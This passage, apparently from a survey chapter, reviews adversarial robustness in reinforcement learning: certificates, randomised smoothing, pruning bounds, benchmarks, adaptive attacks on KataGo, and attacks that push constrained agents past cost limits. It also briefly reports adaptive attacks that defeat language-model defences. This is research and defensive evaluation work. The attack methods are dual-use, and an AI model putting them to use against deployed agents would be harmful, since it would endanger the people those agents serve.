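The worst-case return lies somewhere in the range marked with double lines. Better attacks move the right end of this range inward, and better proofs move the left end inward. One agent provably has a better worst case than another only if its certificate is higher than the other's return under some attack. If the two agents' ranges overlap, these bounds don't show which agent has the better worst case.

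An agent's score under a tested attack can be far above the worst-case score estimated from proved bounds. Oikarinen and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient attack from the early Atari experiments in several small steps, to attack a Pong agent that had no robustness training. With each pixel shifted by at most 1/255, the agent still won 21 to 0. They then used proved bounds on the network's outputs to work out which actions an attacker might be able to cause in each frame. Following every possible sequence of these actions would give a true lower limit on the agent's score, provided the game and the policy are deterministic, but it takes exponential time. They instead computed the greedy worst-case reward, which assumes that the agent always takes the possible action its policy rates lowest. By this measure the same agent scored −21, the lowest possible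 score, so the two results together do not rule out any worst-case score. Part of the gap may come from the bounds, which are often loose for networks whose training did not take them into account.

The greedy measure can still give a useful warning. Oikarinen and colleagues compared two agents with different robustness training on the Atari game RoadRunner. Under a PGD attack of strength 1/255, the agents scored almost the same, 44,300 and 44,445, while the greedy measure gave 0 and 45,770. At 5/255, the PGD scores also differed widely, at 3,350 and 23,820. But the greedy measure is not a certificate, because the action that looks worst now may not lead to the worst outcome. In a small check on the game Freeway, at two of the five attack strengths, it overestimated the worst-case score in 3 of 40 episodes.

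PGD also has a weakness as a test of return because it is designed to change the agent's action, regardless of whether the new action lowers the return. One Freeway agent scored 33.2 without an attack and 33.4 under PGD at 3/255.

### How added noise can certify a policy

Some certificates prove, frame by frame, that no permitted perturbation changes the agent's action. If the proof fails in a single frame, it no longer guarantees anything about the total return. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by certifying the whole episode at once, with a technique called randomised smoothing:

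1. At every step, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its observation before choosing an action.
2. The tester runs many episodes without an attacker and estimates the probability p that the noisy agent succeeds, for example by winning a round of Pong.
3. Under any attack of total size B or less, the probability of success is then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. B limits the attack over the whole episode. It is the square root of the sum of all squared changes to all observations, and the attacker can save it for the moments that matter and react to everything that has happened so far.

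The certificate works because the agent's observations are already random, and shifting a bell curve by less than its width leaves most outcomes about as likely as before. If the noisy agent wins 95% of rounds without an attack, the certificate guarantees a win rate of 74% when the attacker's budget B equals σ, 36% at 2σ and 9% at 3σ. More noise makes the guarantee fall more slowly as B grows, but it also makes the agent play worse. If doubling σ lowers the win rate without an attack to 80%, the guarantee falls from 74% to 63% when B equals the original σ, but rises from 36% to 44% when B is twice the original σ. The better noise level therefore depends on the attacker's expected budget.

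For tasks with more than two outcomes, the tester applies the formula to each level of return and adds up the results. If no return is negative, this gives

expected return under attack ≥ Σᵢ (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) − B/σ)

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the returns from the test episodes in ascending order, r₀ is 0, and pᵢ is the estimated probability of a return of at least rᵢ, minus a margin for sampling error. For 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. Subtracting it makes the result a guarantee with 95% confidence.

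The method assumes that the agent keeps adding noise after deployment, that the attacker changes only observations and stays within B, and that the test episodes resemble real use. For example, measuring p in an empty hospital doesn't certify the agent for a crowded one. The method needs no assumptions about the network, and the environment doesn't have to be a Markov decision process.

In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in a one-round version of Pong, the certified return of the noisy agent was higher than the return of an undefended agent under a tested attack, so the noisy agent's worst case is certainly better. A round of Pong lasts about 100 steps, and Kumar and colleagues found that the certificates did not scale to a full game. Their attacks on the noisy agent also did much less damage than the certificate allows for, and they could not tell whether the certificate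 was loose or the attacks were weak. They proved that the formula is exact for some combination of policy and environment, so a tighter certificate would have to use more information about the particular agent or task.

Certified returns are usually well below what the agent earns in practice. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) note in *CAMP in the Odyssey* that certified returns fall rapidly to zero as the attack budget grows and are far below the same agent's return without noise. Their training method widens the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions, so noise changes the agent's choice less often. The method achieved up to twice the certified return of earlier methods.

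Other certificates cover different measures of return, types of attack or kinds of agent. *CROP* (2021) includes one for a chosen percentile of the return, which matters if an average would hide a few disastrous episodes. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers attacks on actions as well as observations. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends certificates to agents that weigh bad outcomes more heavily. Training an agent to be more risk-averse raised its certified limit up to a point, then lowered it because the policy became too cautious to achieve a high return.

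### Certified robustness under pruning

Pruning removes weights from a neural network, usually to make it smaller and cheaper to run. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, start from the bound on losses that came with the state-adversarial model. That bound depends on how much a false observation can change the policy's action probabilities. They replace this change with something they can compute from the weights:

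greatest loss from any state ≤ α · c · L̃ · ε

The constant α is the same as before, and c depends on how random the policy's actions are. L̃ is the product of the layers' weight sizes, under a chosen measure of size, and it limits how sensitive the network's output can be to its input. Setting a weight to zero can't increase a layer's weight size, so pruning can only lower the bound or leave it unchanged.

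This result is about the bound, and the agent's real worst case can get worse even as the bound improves. Imagine a network that passes a sensor reading along two paths, one with weight 1 and one with weight −1. The paths cancel out, so tampering with the sensor has no effect. If pruning removes one path, L̃ falls, but tampering with the sensor now changes the output.

The bound is also too loose to be informative for the robots in the experiments. Relative to the rewards, α is as large as in the three-state example, and the robots' action noise makes c about 4. Even at the smallest ε tested, 0.05, the bound is below the largest possible loss only if L̃ is below about 0.05, which would require a controller that barely responds to its sensors. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and give a tighter one, but pruning does not always improve the tighter bound.

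Pedley and colleagues measure returns under four attacks, so their figures are upper limits on robustness, although the paper describes the gains as higher certified robustness. They compared four ways of pruning with an unpruned, robustness-trained baseline on three simulated robots, using five separately initialised runs. In 11 of the 12 combinations of pruning method and robot, the average return under attack was 13% to 37% higher than the baseline. In the twelfth it was 10% lower. They report each combination at the pruning level with the best mix of normal and attacked scores, which probably makes pruning look somewhat better than it is. Still, the gains appear on all three robots and seem worth following up, regardless of the certificate's value.

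### Curves over epsilon

All of these results depend on ε. A robustness curve plots return against ε, and the curves of two agents can cross. Oikarinen and colleagues give figures for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, under an attack that pushes the agent's action probabilities as far as possible from normal. Standard PPO is a common training algorithm with no defence. SA-PPO adds Zhang, Chen and colleagues' penalty on changes in behaviour, and RADIAL-PPO is Oikarinen and colleagues' own method. The last two columns are calculated from their figures by linear interpolation.

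| Agent | ε = 0 | 0.0375 | 0.075 | 0.15 | Average over the curve | Average ÷ return at ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5,566 | 5,518 | 5,179 | 1,484 | 4,388 | 0.79 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 4,724 | 4,630 | 4,480 | 4,009 | 4,430 | 0.94 |
| SA-PPO | 4,175 | 4,169 | 4,179 | 4,173 | 4,174 | 1.00 |

At ε = 0.075, the undefended agent performs best of the three and SA-PPO worst. At ε = 0.15 the order is reversed, although the difference between the two defended agents there could be due to chance. A paper that reported only one of these columns could support either ranking, depending on which one it reported.

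Averaging over the curve uses all the data, but the ranking still depends on how the average is calculated. RADIAL-PPO has the highest plain average. Dividing by each agent's own normal return puts SA-PPO first instead, for the same reason that the protected agent with 700 points looked good earlier. The ranking also depends on where the curve stops, and standard PPO would win easily if it ended at 0.075.

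The value of ε used in training also affects the results. Both defended agents were trained at 0.15, where their advantage is greatest. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) also used HalfCheetah in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They found that agents trained against attacks of one fixed size did well at that size, but less well against much weaker or stronger attacks. When agents were trained on randomly chosen sizes, their performance varied less with attack size. Testing only at the training value would therefore tend to favour the defence.

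### Why epsilon has no common meaning

An ε of 0.15 for HalfCheetah applies to rescaled sensor readings, while 1/255 in an Atari game is one step of pixel brightness. Pedley and colleagues used different values even for three similar robots (0.05, 0.075 and 0.15). There is no conversion between these values, so it makes little sense to call an agent that withstands 0.15 in one environment more robust than one that withstands 0.05 in another.

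The measured size of an attack also depends on how distance is defined. If an attack shifts every pixel of an 84 by 84 image by 1/255 for 100 frames, its size is 0.004 when the limit ε applies to each pixel, 0.33 when it applies to the Euclidean length of the change to each frame, and 3.3 when the limit applies to that length over the whole episode, as B does in randomised smoothing.

Within a single environment, the same ε can be harmless in one state and decisive in another. In an example from Schott and colleagues, an agent in open country may cope with losing nearly all its sensor information, but the same loss makes crossing a narrow bridge virtually impossible. They propose setting the strength of an attack by its consequences, so that a chosen fraction of the gap between the normal and the worst-case return remains achievable. Attack strengths set this way would be easier to compare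 across tasks, but they require an estimate of the worst case, which is hard to obtain. For a physical system, it may be more practical to state ε in ordinary units, such as an error of 20 centimetres in the hospital robot's distance readings.

### RoAd-RL and Gimitest

Two open-source tools from the summer of 2026 are meant to make such tests easier to run and repeat. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) provides a fixed benchmark, while *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework for users to write their own tests.

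| | RoAd-RL (June 2026) | Gimitest (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Three gradient attacks on observations: one-step (FGSM), ten-step (PGD) and one that alters only the most influential readings (JSMA) | Written by the user; the one adversarial example is FGSM on Mountain Car |
| Defences | Seven filters that clean up observations | None built in |
| Metrics | Return, worst episodes, safety violations, area under the curve over ε | Defined by the user, with logs of every step |
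| Budgets | ε = 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05 | None fixed |
| Seeds | 3, with 40 episodes for each seed and ε | None fixed |

The RoAd-RL benchmark covers six agents, trained with three algorithms on a moon-landing task and a motorway-driving task. Combining these agents with every attack and defence gives 192 configurations and 115,200 episodes. The main score is the area under the curve over ε, divided by the area for the same agent with no attack or defence, so 1 means no loss.

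On the landing task, which of two undefended agents looks more robust depends on the attack. The DQN agent scored 0.79 under the one-step attack and 0.85 under the ten-step attack, while an agent trained with another algorithm, SAC, scored 0.97 and 0.59. None of these scores is the worst case, since even the supposedly stronger ten-step attack did less damage to the DQN agent than the one-step attack did.

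Several defences did more harm than the attacks. A detector that replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones brought the DQN agent's score down to about −2.02 under all three attacks. The score barely changed with the attack, so an experimenter who looked only at the drop in return might have called this agent very robust. Averaging the last three observations was the most reliable defence on the landing task, where it raised the SAC agent's lowest score from 0.59 to 0.75, but on the motorway it roughly halved the score of an SAC agent that the attacks had hardly affected. Another motorway agent scored exactly 1.000 in every reported combination. A policy that does the same thing whatever it observes would produce this result, so a perfect score may be weak evidence of how well an agent handles false information.

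The benchmark has one trained agent per task and algorithm, and the three seeds vary only the test episodes. It therefore can't show whether a second agent trained the same way would behave similarly. The attacks also have access to the policy but not the defence, so they aren't designed to get around it.

Gross and colleagues let users insert their own code before and after each step and each reset of the environment. In their Mountain Car example, they marked the states in which the attack changed the agent's action. This gives an attack success rate for single actions but doesn't show whether the car still reached the top of the hill. In another example, on the landing task, they searched for initial pushes that make the spacecraft crash. Three search methods found failures in different regions, which is a good reason to use more than one.

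Neither tool comes with a governance measure to test. A policy trained under a constraint fits into RoAd-RL like any other policy, but a shield doesn't fit as a defence, because Mohan and colleagues define a defence as something that takes in an observation and returns an observation. A user could build the shield into the environment and count safety violations, but the standard metrics would not distinguish the actions the policy proposed from those the shield let through. Gimitest is better suited because the code that runs before each step receives the proposed action and the code that runs after it receives the resulting state. The user would still have to write the shield, the attack and the code that counts safety violations, and results from two laboratories would be comparable only if they had also agreed on budgets and seeds.

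## Attackers that adapt to the defence

The attacks in the RoAd-RL benchmark use the agent's policy but ignore the filter that protects it. A real attacker whose attack stops working can look for another. In a static attack, the attacker fixes the method before the defence is known, while in an adaptive attack, the attacker builds or tunes it against the defended agent.

Static attacks tend to make a defence look better than it is. Suppose the supplier of the hospital robot finds a printed pattern that sends it into the theatre corridor in 60 of 100 runs. The supplier retrains the robot on photographs of the pattern until the pattern no longer sends it there. A slightly different pattern that nobody has looked for may still work in 60 of 100 runs, in which case the retraining has not improved the robot's worst-case performance.

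*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Under adaptive attack, the rate rose above 90% for most of the twelve. Some newer tests are adaptive by design, such as the benchmark *AutoDojo* (2026), which re-tunes its attacks on language-model agents for each defence.

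### Two forms of robustness training

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) divides methods for training agents to withstand false observations into two families. The first, usually called adversarial training, trains the agent on attacked episodes. The second adds a penalty to the training objective for policies that respond too strongly to small changes in the observation.

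In each round of adversarial training, an attacker looks for false observations that harm the current policy, the agent acts on them and collects rewards, and the learning algorithm updates the policy as usual. This often failed in early experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, which earned a return of 3,168 with ordinary training. When they attacked half of the training steps, its return in tests without an attack was 174, and when they attacked every step, it was 6. A Pong agent trained in a similar way scored 10 instead of 21 in normal play and still lost every point under attack. Perhaps an agent that can't yet walk learns little from false readings. Newer methods usually train the attacker by reinforcement learning too, which requires many additional episodes.

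A penalty needs no attacked episodes. Zhang and colleagues start from their bound on losses, which is small if no permitted false observation changes the action probabilities much. Training then minimises

L + λ · R

where L is the usual training loss, R is the penalty and λ is its weight. For a robot whose policy chooses each motor command from a bell curve, the penalty is

R = ½ · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of Σᵢ [(μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ]²

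μᵢ(s) is the centre of the bell curve for motor i in state s, and σᵢ is its width, which does not depend on the state. The maximum is at the permitted false observation ŝ that shifts the commands most, and the outer sum runs over the states the agent visited in training. Suppose there is one motor with σ = 0.2, and in some state the worst false observation shifts its command by 0.1. That state adds ½ · (0.1/0.2)² = 0.125 to the penalty, and a standard inequality limits the total variation distance D to √(0.125/2) = 0.25.

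The maximum is hard to compute exactly for a neural network, so Zhang and colleagues either minimise a provable upper limit on it or search for a bad ŝ with noisy gradient steps. They add noise because the gradient is zero at ŝ = s, the natural starting point for the search.

For agents that choose from a list of actions, such as DQN agents in Atari games, each state adds

max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

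where Q is the agent's estimate of an action's value, a* is the action it ranks highest in the true state, and c is a small positive number. The term is positive if some permitted observation makes another action look better than a*. Once a* leads by at least c under every permitted observation, the penalty can't fall any further.

These penalties worked much better than early adversarial training. With the search version, a simulated humanoid's return fell from 6,624 without an attack to 6,074 under the strongest of five attacks, while an undefended humanoid's fell from 5,271 to 884. The gain was smaller for Hopper, whose return under the strongest attack rose from 734 to 1,403, well below its 3,523 without an attack.

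Andam and colleagues have since corrected the constant α in the bound to 2 · max |R| / (1 − γ)², where R is the reward. For the earlier three-state example, this gives 20,000 instead of about 19,800, so the bound is about as loose as before.

### An attack on a superhuman Go program

The clearest comparison of defended and undefended agents comes from the board game Go. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, chose Go because it should be easy to defend. The best programs play far better than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and, at least in principle, playing well against attackers doesn't require playing worse against anyone else.

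In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source program at the time of the study, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Search is measured in visits, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits per move. Earlier research had produced an attacker that won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. People can easily stop this cyclic attack by capturing the stones inside the ring first, and the attacker loses to amateurs.

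The attacker has what Tseng and colleagues call grey-box access. It can give KataGo's network any board position and see the output, but it can't see the weights or compute gradients. It learns by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies during its own search. All attackers in the evaluation used 600 visits per move.

A Go board has no natural equivalent of ε, so Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three other ways:

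- Human robustness means that the program makes no game-losing mistakes that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. More exactly, there must be no point in a game at which such a person could take over and consistently do much better, on purpose and without hindsight.
- Training-compute robustness is the least computing needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. Experiments can only give an upper limit, since a cheaper attacker may exist. For a 50% win rate, the figure can't exceed the cost of training the program itself, because a copy of the program would win half the games.
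- Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the program's win rate against an attacker rises when it searches more.

### Three defences for KataGo

KataGo's developer had already introduced one defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of the program's training games against itself, and later a few tenths of a percent, started from hand-written positions that contained the cyclic attack. This worked very well against the original attacker. According to the project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a network from May 2023 won 94.1% of its games against it without search.

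Tseng and colleagues then tuned the attacker against a defended network that had cut the attacker's win rate to 0%. Tuning raised the win rate back to 92% and took 8% of the computing used for the defence. The tuned attacker used a slight variant of the old strategy. They also trained an attacker with a new strategy, the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits.

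In February 2024 the developer added positions from both kinds of attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to 0%, and that of a tuned cyclic attacker at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3%. But an earlier cyclic attacker, after another 293 GPU-days of training (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), won 75% of its games against the May network at 4,096 visits.

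Tseng and colleagues also tested iterated adversarial training as a defence, alternating between training the defender and training the attacker for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The final defender beat all eight attackers it had met. The researchers then trained a new attacker without access to any of the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's compute.

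KataGo and other vulnerable programs use convolutional networks, which process the board in small patches and might therefore misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues also trained a program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players, but a tuned cyclic attacker won 78% of games against it, so convolutions are not the sole cause of the weakness. The cause may be self-play training, in which a program rarely meets an opponent that exploits its mistakes.

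| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing as share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
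| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | New cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | New cyclic | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

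The last column includes the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from, and all of the defender's training. For the nine-round defence, the defender's total is 28,296 GPU-days, including 21,681 for the original KataGo network and several thousand for training attackers. The nine defence runs took only 282 GPU-days. The new attacker took 1,401, which is less than 5% of the total but about five times what the defence runs used. The result shows that an attacker can beat a program with far less computing than it took to build the program. It does not show that attacking takes less computing than adding a defence.

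### What the defences achieved

Defending against a known attack was effective and took relatively little computing. In the second round, the defender learned to beat the current attacker in 16 GPU-days, while training the next attacker took 439. Over all nine rounds, the attack runs used 18 times as much computing as the defence runs.

The nine-round defence also made the program harder to beat when it searched a lot. The new attacker never won more than a few percent of games at 4,096 visits, where the original attacker had won 97% against undefended KataGo. The defence brought no such gain at low search levels. The new attacker was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended program. The ninth-round attacker won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits, so more search doesn't solve the problem either.

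None of the defended programs was human-robust, because an amateur can stop these attacks almost every time. The nine-round defence also weakened the program's ordinary play. With 4,096 visits on each side, the undefended program won 66% of games against the defended one.

The attackers trained in rounds 5, 6 and 8 won few games once the defender used 16 visits or more. The ninth-round attacker later beat the defenders from all three rounds at 4,096 visits, so the earlier attackers had probably got stuck on poor strategies. A failed adaptive attack is therefore only weak evidence of robustness, because it may have failed due to how the attacker was trained.

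The strongest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, the month KataGo began to release a larger and stronger type of network. Nobody appears to have published a newer study of attacks on defended versions of KataGo or a comparable test of the larger networks, so it is unclear whether the larger networks have the same weakness.

### 2,328 attackers

A single adaptive attacker can fail by bad luck, so a tester can train many. Suppose 1% of possible training settings produce a strong attacker, and the tester tries n settings at random. The chance that none of them produces a strong attacker is 0.99ⁿ, which is 74% for 30 settings, 11% for 216 and practically zero for 2,000.

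Andam and colleagues did this in September 2026 for simulated robots. For each combination of defence and robot, they trained 2,328 attackers with different settings, compared with 30, 50 or 216 in earlier studies. One of the three families of attackers learns to estimate the value of the agent's actions and looks for false observations that lead to bad ones. The other two use reinforcement learning to choose the false observations. Testing eight defences on three robots took about 33,000 processor-hours.

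All eight defences are penalty-based. SA, by Zhang and colleagues, penalises changes in the policy's output. RADIAL, by Oikarinen and colleagues, computes the training loss as if an attacker had made good actions less likely and bad ones more likely. WocaR favours actions whose value stays high under the worst attack. The three RaC methods are Andam and colleagues' own. The table gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under any of the three families.

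| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| WocaR | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| WocaR + SA | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
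| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 → 4,670 | 2,782 → 1,157 | 4,434 → 1,603 |

Agents trained with only one penalty often lost most of their return under attack. In Walker2d, a two-legged walker, agents trained with SA, RADIAL or WocaR alone all lost more than 80%. Adding SA to RADIAL or WocaR raised the lowest return on every robot, by as much as 4,486 points. Andam and colleagues offer a theoretical reason, based on new bounds they proved on the loss from an attack. Each bound contains both the RADIAL or WocaR term and the distance D that SA penalises, so reducing only one of the two can leave the bound large.

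The RaC methods adjust the weight λ during training instead of fixing it in advance. For RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, the rule is

λ ← max{0, λ + ν · (C − Δ)}

where C is an estimated upper limit on the loss from an attack, Δ is the loss the designer will tolerate and ν is a step size. The penalty gets heavier while the estimated loss is above the tolerated one and lighter when it is below. A RaC method had the best worst result on each robot, though in two cases a RaC method did slightly worse than the fixed penalty it builds on. The tolerance is a training target, not a guarantee. For Hopper, the reported RaC-Radial agent apparently used a tolerance of 20%, yet its return fell by 43% under attack. A stricter tolerance doesn't always help either. With RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah, reducing it from 20% to 10% lowered the return under one family of attacks from 4,680 to 888.

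The way Andam and colleagues chose the agents affects these figures. For each method, they first picked agents with good normal returns and dropped those that did badly against 40 attackers. They then ran the full test on the rest and reported the agent that held up best. Reporting only the best agent makes every method look somewhat better than it is. But first picking agents by normal return may have favoured those with a light penalty, which could explain part of the collapse. The comparison also has no undefended agent, so it ranks the defences without showing how much each one adds.

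The 401 for SA in Walker2d is well below Zhang and colleagues' original results, in which agents trained with the same kind of penalty still scored at least 2,076 under the strongest attack tested. Stronger attackers probably explain some of the gap, but the agents also differed.

### Small pixel changes, blur and rotation

Both kinds of robustness training depend on a perturbation set, and an agent that withstands every attack within that set may fail as soon as the attacker leaves it. Zhang and colleagues' Pong agents show this well. With every pixel shifted by at most 1/255, their undefended agent lost every point, for a score of −21, and their penalty-trained agent won every point, for a score of 21. (Oikarinen and colleagues' undefended Pong agent, which survived an attack of this size, was a different agent.)

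In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the same penalty against other changes to the image. They compared it with a denoiser, a separate model that tries to reconstruct the true image from the altered one and the preceding images. The first two rows below combine their figures with those of Zhang and colleagues.

| Change to the image | Undefended | Penalty-trained | With denoiser |
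|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Each pixel by up to 1/255 | −21 | 21 | 20.8 (different learning algorithm) |
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 |
| Rotation by one degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 |
| Small shift | −21 | −21 | 17.8 |
| Realistic false image | −21 | −21 | −14 |

A one-degree rotation hardly matters to a person, but it changes the pixels along the edges of the ball and paddles by far more than 1/255, so the penalty did not cover such images. An attacker can exploit this without adapting to the agent, because blurring or rotating an image requires no knowledge of the policy. A dirty lens or a slightly crooked camera on the hospital robot could have a similar effect by accident.

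Even in an easier game, the penalty didn't always help against image changes outside the set it covered. In Freeway, where the agent must cross a busy road, the penalty-trained agent scored higher than the undefended one on blurred images (27 against 18) but lower on rotated ones (21 against 26.6).

The denoiser worked against all of these simple changes because they leave the content of the scene intact, with the ball in the same place relative to the paddles. Sun and colleagues therefore designed an attack that changes the content, for example by moving the ball, while keeping the image realistic. This reduced the score with the denoiser to −14, and a variant that shows the agent a consistent but imaginary game reduced it to about −21. The attacker in these tests knows the policy and the defence and sees the true state at every step, which is a strong assumption outside a simulator. More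 fundamentally, if the false image is a perfectly plausible picture of a different situation, no processing of that image alone can recover the true state, so the agent needs another source of information.

### When a higher cost to the attacker is enough

A defender could reply that no lock is unbreakable and that a defence is useful if it makes attacks more expensive. Tseng and colleagues' results partly support this, since their nine-round defence made KataGo much harder to beat at high search levels. Whether the extra cost protects anyone depends on what kind of cost it is. An attacker's expected profit is roughly

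n · (p · v − c) − F

where n is the number of targets, p the chance of success against each, v the value of a success, c the cost of attacking each target and F the one-off cost of developing the attack.

Suppose an attack on delivery robots costs 30,000 euros to develop and nothing to repeat, works 80% of the time and brings in 500 euros per success. It pays once there are more than 75 robots to attack. A defence that doubles the development cost raises this number to 150, which protects a robot model sold to a few hospitals but not one sold to thousands. If a defence instead makes each attack cost more than the 400 euros it earns on average, the attack loses money however many robots there are.

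Robustness training mostly increases the work needed to develop an attack, because every copy of an agent has the same policy and an attack that works on one copy will usually work on the others. In Go, repeating an attack takes almost no effort. A human expert learned to carry out several of the attacks by hand, including against the defended programs. Giving each robot a different policy might force attackers to repeat some of the development work for each target, but only if attacks don't transfer between policies. Without tuning, the original cyclic attacker won only 2.5% of games against the vision transformer at 512 visits, so transfer can be weak, but tuning then restored most of the attacker's strength.

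The extra computing a defence forces attackers to use also has to be large compared with what they have available. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between defences that would take more computing to break than anyone has, as in cryptography, and those that a cluster of graphics processors can break within a day. The measured requirement is only that of the least demanding attack found so far, so a better method of training attackers could suddenly reduce it.

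Finally, even a modest increase in the compute needed for an attack may help a defender who can update quickly. On average, a defence run in the Go study took about 31 GPU-days and an attack run about 568. A defender who noticed each new attack and retrained at once could force attackers to use far more compute than the defender. This would require the defender to recognise attacks when they happen and to accept the losses before each update. An online Go server can tolerate some lost games, but a hospital can't wait until its robot is attacked during surgery to start retraining it.

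## Constraints learned in training

The defences in the Go and robot studies were meant to preserve an agent's performance under attack. An agent trained under a constraint must also keep its cost within a limit, and an attacker may care more about making it exceed that limit than about reducing its performance.

### How an agent learns a constraint

The constrained Markov decision process is the formal name for the problem set out earlier, of maximising expected return while expected total cost stays within a limit, here written κ instead of d. The usual method puts a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, on cost:

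max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of V_r(π) − λ · (V_c(π) − κ)

V_r is the policy's expected return and V_c its expected cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical rule for the price:

λ ← max{0, λ + α · (C − κ)}

where C is the measured cost and α a step size. The price rises while the cost is above the limit, and falls or stays at zero while it is below.

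Suppose the hospital robot has two routes. The shortcut gives a return of 10 but takes the robot through the forbidden corridor for 20 seconds. The detour gives a return of 7 and avoids the corridor. The limit κ is 5 seconds. The shortcut is better when 20λ is less than 3, which means λ is below 0.15. With α = 0.004, λ rises from 0 to 0.18 in three rounds, and the robot switches to the detour. Two rounds later, λ has dropped to 0.14 and the shortcut is better again. The robot then takes the shortcut in one round out of four, so it averages exactly 5 seconds in the corridor per round.

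Practical algorithms damp these swings. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) also criticises adjusting the penalty only after a breach, and proposes one that starts before the policy reaches the limit.

The constraint applies to an average, so a robot that stays out of the corridor on 95 deliveries and spends 100 seconds there on each of the other five meets a limit of 5 seconds per delivery. The average also covers only conditions like those in training, with no attacker, and only the harms included in the cost function.

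### Why the best permitted policy sits on the limit

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, argued that constrained agents have a weakness that comes from the optimisation problem itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. A policy is permitted if its expected cost is at most κ. The best permitted policy is the one with the highest return.
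2. A problem is "tempting" if some policy earns more than the best permitted one. In the hospital, always taking the short cut is such a policy.
3. Every tempting policy breaks the constraint. If one of them kept to it, that policy would itself be the best permitted one.
4. Now suppose the best permitted policy had an expected cost below κ. The agent could toss a weighted coin before each episode and follow a tempting policy just often enough to raise the average cost to κ. This mixture would be permitted and would earn more, which is a contradiction. The best permitted policy therefore has an expected cost of exactly κ.
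5. Any attack that adds cost, however little, takes this policy over the limit.

If the hospital robot always takes the detour, it earns 7 points and uses none of its 5-second allowance. If it takes the short cut on a quarter of deliveries, it earns 7.75 points and uses the whole allowance. An attacker who then causes one more short cut in every 100 deliveries raises the average use to 5.2 seconds, which exceeds the allowance.

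An average of 5.2 may hardly matter, and the argument does not show how far over the limit an attack can push the agent. It is also about the best possible policy, which training may not find.

### Added cost and undiminished return

Liu and colleagues measure an attack in two ways:

effectiveness = V_c(under attack) − V_c(no attack)

stealth = V_r(under attack) − V_r(no attack)

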